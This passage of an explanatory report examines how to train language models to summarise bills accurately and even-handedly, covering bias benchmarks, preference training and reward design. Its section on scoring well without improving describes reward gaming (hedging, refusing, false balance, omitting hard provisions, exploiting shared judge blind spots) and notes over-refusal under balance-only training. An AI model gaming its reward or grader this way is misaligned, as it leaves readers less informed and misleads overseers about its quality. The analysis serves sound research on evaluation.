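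Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, the first request is to defend Democratic healthcare policy and the second is to defend Republican healthcare policy. A judge model marks whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) later ran the same requests on newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*.

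| Developer | 2025 model, tested by Anthropic | 2026 model, tested by Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |

Different settings may explain part of the fall in Grok's score. Anthropic tested Grok 4 with its system prompt and found that such prompts can change a model's score appreciably, so the fall doesn't prove that the model became more biased.

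Neither company's test is designed to evaluate summaries. OpenAI's test consists of questions, and the tasks Anthropic lists include persuasive essays, stories and jokes. A model could write equally good essays for landlords and tenants and still drop the exception from a summary of the deposit bill.

### Learning from pairs of summaries

The most common way to train a model towards such targets uses preference pairs, in which somebody has marked one of two answers as better. Developers used to train a separate reward model on these pairs first, to predict which answer people would prefer. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips that step and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For each pair, it tries to reduce this quantity:

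loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(*w*) ÷ *p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*) ÷ *p*₀(*l*))])

Here *w* is the better summary and *l* the worse one. A summary's probability is *p* under the model being trained and *p*₀ under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how close the trained model stays to the original.

Suppose *w* is the accurate summary of the deposit bill and *l* is the same summary with "may" in place of "must". Before training, *p* equals *p*₀ for both, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the accurate summary twice as likely and the faulty one half as likely, the bracket is 1.39. With *β* at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on how much the probability of one summary changes relative to the other, so it can also fall when both become less likely, provided the faulty one's probability shrinks by a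 larger factor.

Pairs like this one would be easy to make. A program could take summaries that lawyers have approved and introduce small errors, much as Baral did with Quebec statutes to test automatic checks. It would need to change "may" to "must" as well as "must" to "may", or the model might just learn to write "must" more often. Pairs about slant are harder to make because somebody has to choose the better summary. A tenant would probably prefer "Landlords must give renters their money back", while a landlord would probably prefer "Housing providers must refund deposits".

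### Rewarding supported claims

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a summary, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues used an entailment check, which tests whether the source supports the summary, as the score. The resulting summaries were considerably more faithful to their sources, according to both automatic measures and human raters. The researchers also noted the risk that a model can become more consistent by saying less or by copying the source. Copying doesn't help readers who need a summary because they can't follow a statute's wording.

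In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues used an automatic check to rank a model's answers by their share of correct claims, then trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the more accurate one. The trained model made 58% fewer factual errors than Llama 2's ordinary chat version in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions. These tasks rely on the model's memory, as naming an existing law does, whereas a summary of a bill should rely mainly on the bill's text.

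Either method, if applied to bills, would fail to correct errors that its check misses, so the training data would have to include the existing law that each bill affects. Otherwise the model could get a perfect score for a summary with an error like the one in the Massachusetts tax summary.

### Neutral summaries from opposed sources

Some researchers have tried to train models to be neutral by giving them sources that disagree. For *NeuS* (2022), Lee, Bang and colleagues collected news articles from the left, centre and right about the same events, along with neutral summaries, and trained a model to write the summaries from the articles. The model wrote a neutral headline first, because headlines are a good guide to how an article frames its subject. The model sometimes invented content that was politically slanted as well as false.

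The task remains hard for newer models, as Huang and colleagues' tests with balanced sets of articles showed.

Bakker and colleagues (2022) used people with opposing views instead of opposing articles. They used group members' ratings to train a model to write statements the group could agree on, and people preferred its statements to those of a model that had only been given instructions. Phan and colleagues call this the closest earlier method to their own. Bakker and colleagues' method would suit the disagreement over Proposition 39's title, where ratings from only one side would be misleading.

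The two campaigns' arguments are the obvious opposing sources on a ballot measure, but a model trained to reconcile them would still need to read the operative text. Both campaigns may leave out something important, and some measures, such as Proposition 58, have only one funded campaign.

### Training for consistent treatment

Phan and colleagues developed the most relevant recent method. They argue that political bias often shows only when someone compares a model's answers on matching subjects, because each answer might seem reasonable alone. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long criticism of Christianity but declined to write a general attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead.

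One measure, sentiment consistency, is how evenly a model treats matching subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, in its wording and framing. A judge model compares the model's answers on the two subjects using a list of 38 techniques, including cherry-picking and leaving out context. The other measure, helpfulness consistency, is how fully and directly the model answers, averaged over requests about both sides.

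The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, on about 500 requests for each aim. For half the training, a judge rewarded helpful answers. For the other half, it compared each answer with two examples, one leaning left and one leaning right, and gave the highest score for a position midway between them. The reward multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score:

reward = balance × helpfulness

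Because the researchers multiplied the two scores, an answer with no useful content gets no reward, however balanced it is. Adding the scores would have given a perfectly balanced refusal half the available reward.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
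| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model outscored every larger model in the comparison on both measures. Its score on Anthropic's test also rose from 82% to 98%, though that test closely resembles the helpfulness half of the training. Even so, its sentiment score of 61.5% indicates a lot of uneven treatment.

Training the model's tone also shifted the preferences it expressed. Its choices between US policy proposals became more centrist, and it valued the lives of people from different racial groups more equally. Both changes may be welcome, but the researchers had not aimed for them.

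The requests asked the model to praise or criticise political subjects rather than explain a bill. The method could carry over quite easily if researchers replaced these requests with pairs of mirror-image bills, such as the deposit bill and the version in which a tenant owes the landlord for repairs, but nobody appears to have tried this.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment with another approach, in which a model learns from answers labeled by political slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Users would then ask it for an "UNBIASED" answer. The researchers hypothesize that the model will infer what this label means from the others and write more even-handedly. If this works, developers would not need a neutral example for every topic, which would be useful for bills because people rarely agree on what a neutral example would be.

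Instructions can also change a model's slant without training. In research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, as described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers that more users trusted. But when Phan and colleagues tried Anthropic's published instructions on Claude, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about as much. Users may trust an answer more partly because it makes fewer firm claims.

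### A reward for the deposit bill

A reward for summaries of bills would need to combine accuracy, completeness and fairness. One simple version is:

reward = supported − *a* × missing − *b* × gap

"Supported" is the share of the summary's claims that the bill and existing law support, and "missing" is the share of key points that the summary leaves out. "Gap" is the difference between tenants' and landlords' average fairness ratings, as a fraction of a ten-point scale. The weights *a* and *b* determine how much "missing" and "gap" matter.

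Suppose lawyers have listed four key points for the deposit bill: the 30-day deadline, the 90-day deadline after notice of damage, the fact that the first is new, and the fact that the second already exists. Here are three possible summaries:

> Landlords who serve no notice of damage would have to return deposits within 30 days after a tenancy ends. They now have no deadline. Landlords who serve notice would still have 90 days.

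> **Short:** Landlords must return deposits within 30 days after a tenancy ends, or within 90 days of serving notice of damage.

> **Vague:** The bill concerns rental deposits.

Every claim in all three summaries is true, so each scores 1 for support. The full summary includes every key point, the short one misses half of them and the vague one misses them all. The ratings are invented. The full summary draws attention to the lack of a deadline, so tenants rate it 8 and landlords rate it 5, a gap of 0.3. Tenants rate the short one 7 and landlords rate it 6, a gap of 0.1. Both groups rate the vague one 6, so there is no gap. The table keeps *a* at 0.5 and changes only *b*.

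| Summary | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | **0.70** | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Short | 0.65 | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

For example, when *b* is 2, the short summary's reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.55. As the penalty for disagreement grows, the summary with the highest reward changes from the full one to the short one, and then to the one that gives readers almost no information.

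A heavy penalty for disagreement can even reward a false statement. Suppose the model replaces "At present they have no deadline" with "Most landlords already do this", which neither the bill nor existing law supports. Landlords like the new sentence, so the gap shrinks to 0.1. Only two of the summary's three claims are now supported, and it misses one key point. It scores 0.44 when *b* is 1, below the full, accurate summary's 0.70, but when *b* is 3 it scores 0.24 and beats the full summary's 0.10.

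Multiplying the parts, as Phan's team did, works better here. If the reward is the supported share multiplied by the share of key points included and by one minus the gap, the full summary scores 0.70. The short summary and the one with the false claim score 0.45 each, and the vague one scores zero. The result still depends on the lawyers' list. If they had listed only the two deadlines, the short summary would have scored highest, at 0.90, because it would have covered both and divided the raters less.

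### How models learn to score well without improving

Phan and colleagues warn that training only for even sentiment pushes a model towards hedging and refusing. AI graders can miss this. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to check the company's usual grader on 250 requests. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader might likewise pass a summary that says only that a bill "addresses the rights of landlords and tenants".

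A summary shows false balance when it treats a settled point as open. Anthropic measures how often a model's answers acknowledge the other side, partly by looking for words such as "however" and "although". Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of answers and Llama 4 in 31%. Doing so is useful in a persuasive essay, but a model that learned to add such words to every summary might write that landlords must return deposits within 30 days, "although some disagree", even though the bill clearly sets that deadline.

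Rewarding the midpoint between two opposed examples carries the same risk. A model trained to land halfway between the two campaigns' claims about the cost of Proposition 39 would have moved away from the Legislative Analyst's estimate, the best available. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus, and that any imbalance in the examples becomes part of what the model learns to treat as balanced. OpenAI's 2025 rule of giving views attention in proportion to the evidence avoids this problem in principle, but it still requires someone to assess the evidence.

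A model can also avoid errors by leaving out difficult provisions, such as the exception in the deposit bill. Rewarding only supported claims does not encourage the model to include them. Penalising missing provisions should help, as long as the list used to check for them includes the difficult ones.

Finally, a model may learn to write whatever its judge scores highly. Phan and colleagues guarded against this by using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in testing, and the improvement held up. But Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges share many of their mistakes, so a second judge may miss the same faults. High agreement between judges doesn't rule this out. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. The models may apply the rules more consistently, or they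 may overlook the same things. A developer could check by having people with opposing views rate a sample of the summaries that both models passed.

Even successful training may not remove a political lean completely. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, the stage that makes a model helpful and safe. The trained model gave neutral answers, but the internal pattern that separates the two parties' positions remained, only disconnected from the answers. A model needs information about each party's positions to describe a dispute, so the pattern isn't a fault in itself, but its persistence means that neutrality could be fragile. A company that trained a neutral chatbot further on legal documents would be wise to test its political balance again.

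### Whether training for truth makes models lean left

A developer who trains a model only to tell the truth, hoping to avoid these political judgements, may still introduce a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) reported this finding in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*.

Researchers trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four sets of facts, making 12 combinations. The facts came from Wikipedia, school science, questions that tend to attract false answers, and a list of obvious truths and falsehoods. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The difference usually grew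 with model size.

Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also favoured left-leaning statements, but the lean varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model leaned left on climate, energy and labour unions, and right on taxation.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that some of the facts were political. About 2% of the items in one set and less than 1% in the others were, but the lean appeared even after the researchers removed them. The second was that the models were picking up on style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for instance, a reward model might confuse the two. A simple program that looked only at short runs of words showed a similar lean when trained on the list of obvious facts, so style may explain the lean in that set, but it didn't explain the lean in the other three.

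The researchers also suggest that the models may have learned links between facts and politics from their original training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) makes this more plausible because it reports a strong correlation between the political content of models' training data and the models' behaviour. It doesn't show that truthfulness is what connects the two.

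The statements are another possible cause, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of every pair. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated text can carry the bias of the model that wrote it. If GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning statements in a more factual tone, a reward model trained on facts would score them higher regardless of their politics.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training models to be honest and harmless necessarily makes them lean left, because those aims overlap with progressive values. The results on taxation are hard to reconcile with this claim, as is research cited in the same paper that found models leaning left on some topics and right on others.

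Nobody appears to have repeated Fulay's experiment with current models. The nearest later evidence is *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which compares models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches them to follow requests. Tuning moved the answers of all three families of open models to the left. Model size made little difference, unlike in Fulay's experiment. Because instruction tuning has many aims besides truthfulness, this result supports the broader finding that training can shift a model's politics, but not the specific finding about truth.

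The effect may be weaker for summaries. Fulay's reward models scored statements on their own, without a source. A reward for faithful summaries depends on whether the bill supports a claim, so it depends less on which statements the model generally rates as true. The risk is probably greatest for a bill's findings and stated purposes. On a bill about labour unions, for example, a reward model that rates pro-union statements as more truthful might favour summaries that repeat the sponsors' reasons as fact. A developer could check for this before training by having the reward model score pairs of accurate summaries, one leaning each way, for several hundred bills.

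### Training on legal text

The political training studies above used essays, opinions, news and general facts, not statutes, bills or ballot measures, so their results may not hold for legal summaries.

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from the study of Icelandic court rulings. Preference training made the summaries more legally accurate than ordinary training on examples did, but it didn't clearly improve the quality of the Icelandic. Automatic scores sometimes disagreed with the experts' judgements, which is a reason not to train on those scores alone. The study is small, and court rulings differ from bills because judges explain their reasoning while drafters usually don't.

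Chae and colleagues tested models on questions with a missing provision and found that more legal training isn't always better. A model trained only on legal questions that have an answer may learn to give one even when it should request more of the law. Training data for summaries should therefore include some bills without the sections they depend on, paired with summaries that identify what is missing.

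Court cases could supply some preference pairs, since judges have rejected some official summaries and approved the replacements, but developers would have to edit the pairs first. For example, a model trained on the rejected "no" statement from the Idaho abortion case and the approved replacement would learn to prefer the phrase "preborn children" along with the corrected exceptions. If an editor first replaced "preserves the life of preborn children by prohibiting abortion" with "prohibits abortion", the model would learn to be accurate without also learning the slant.
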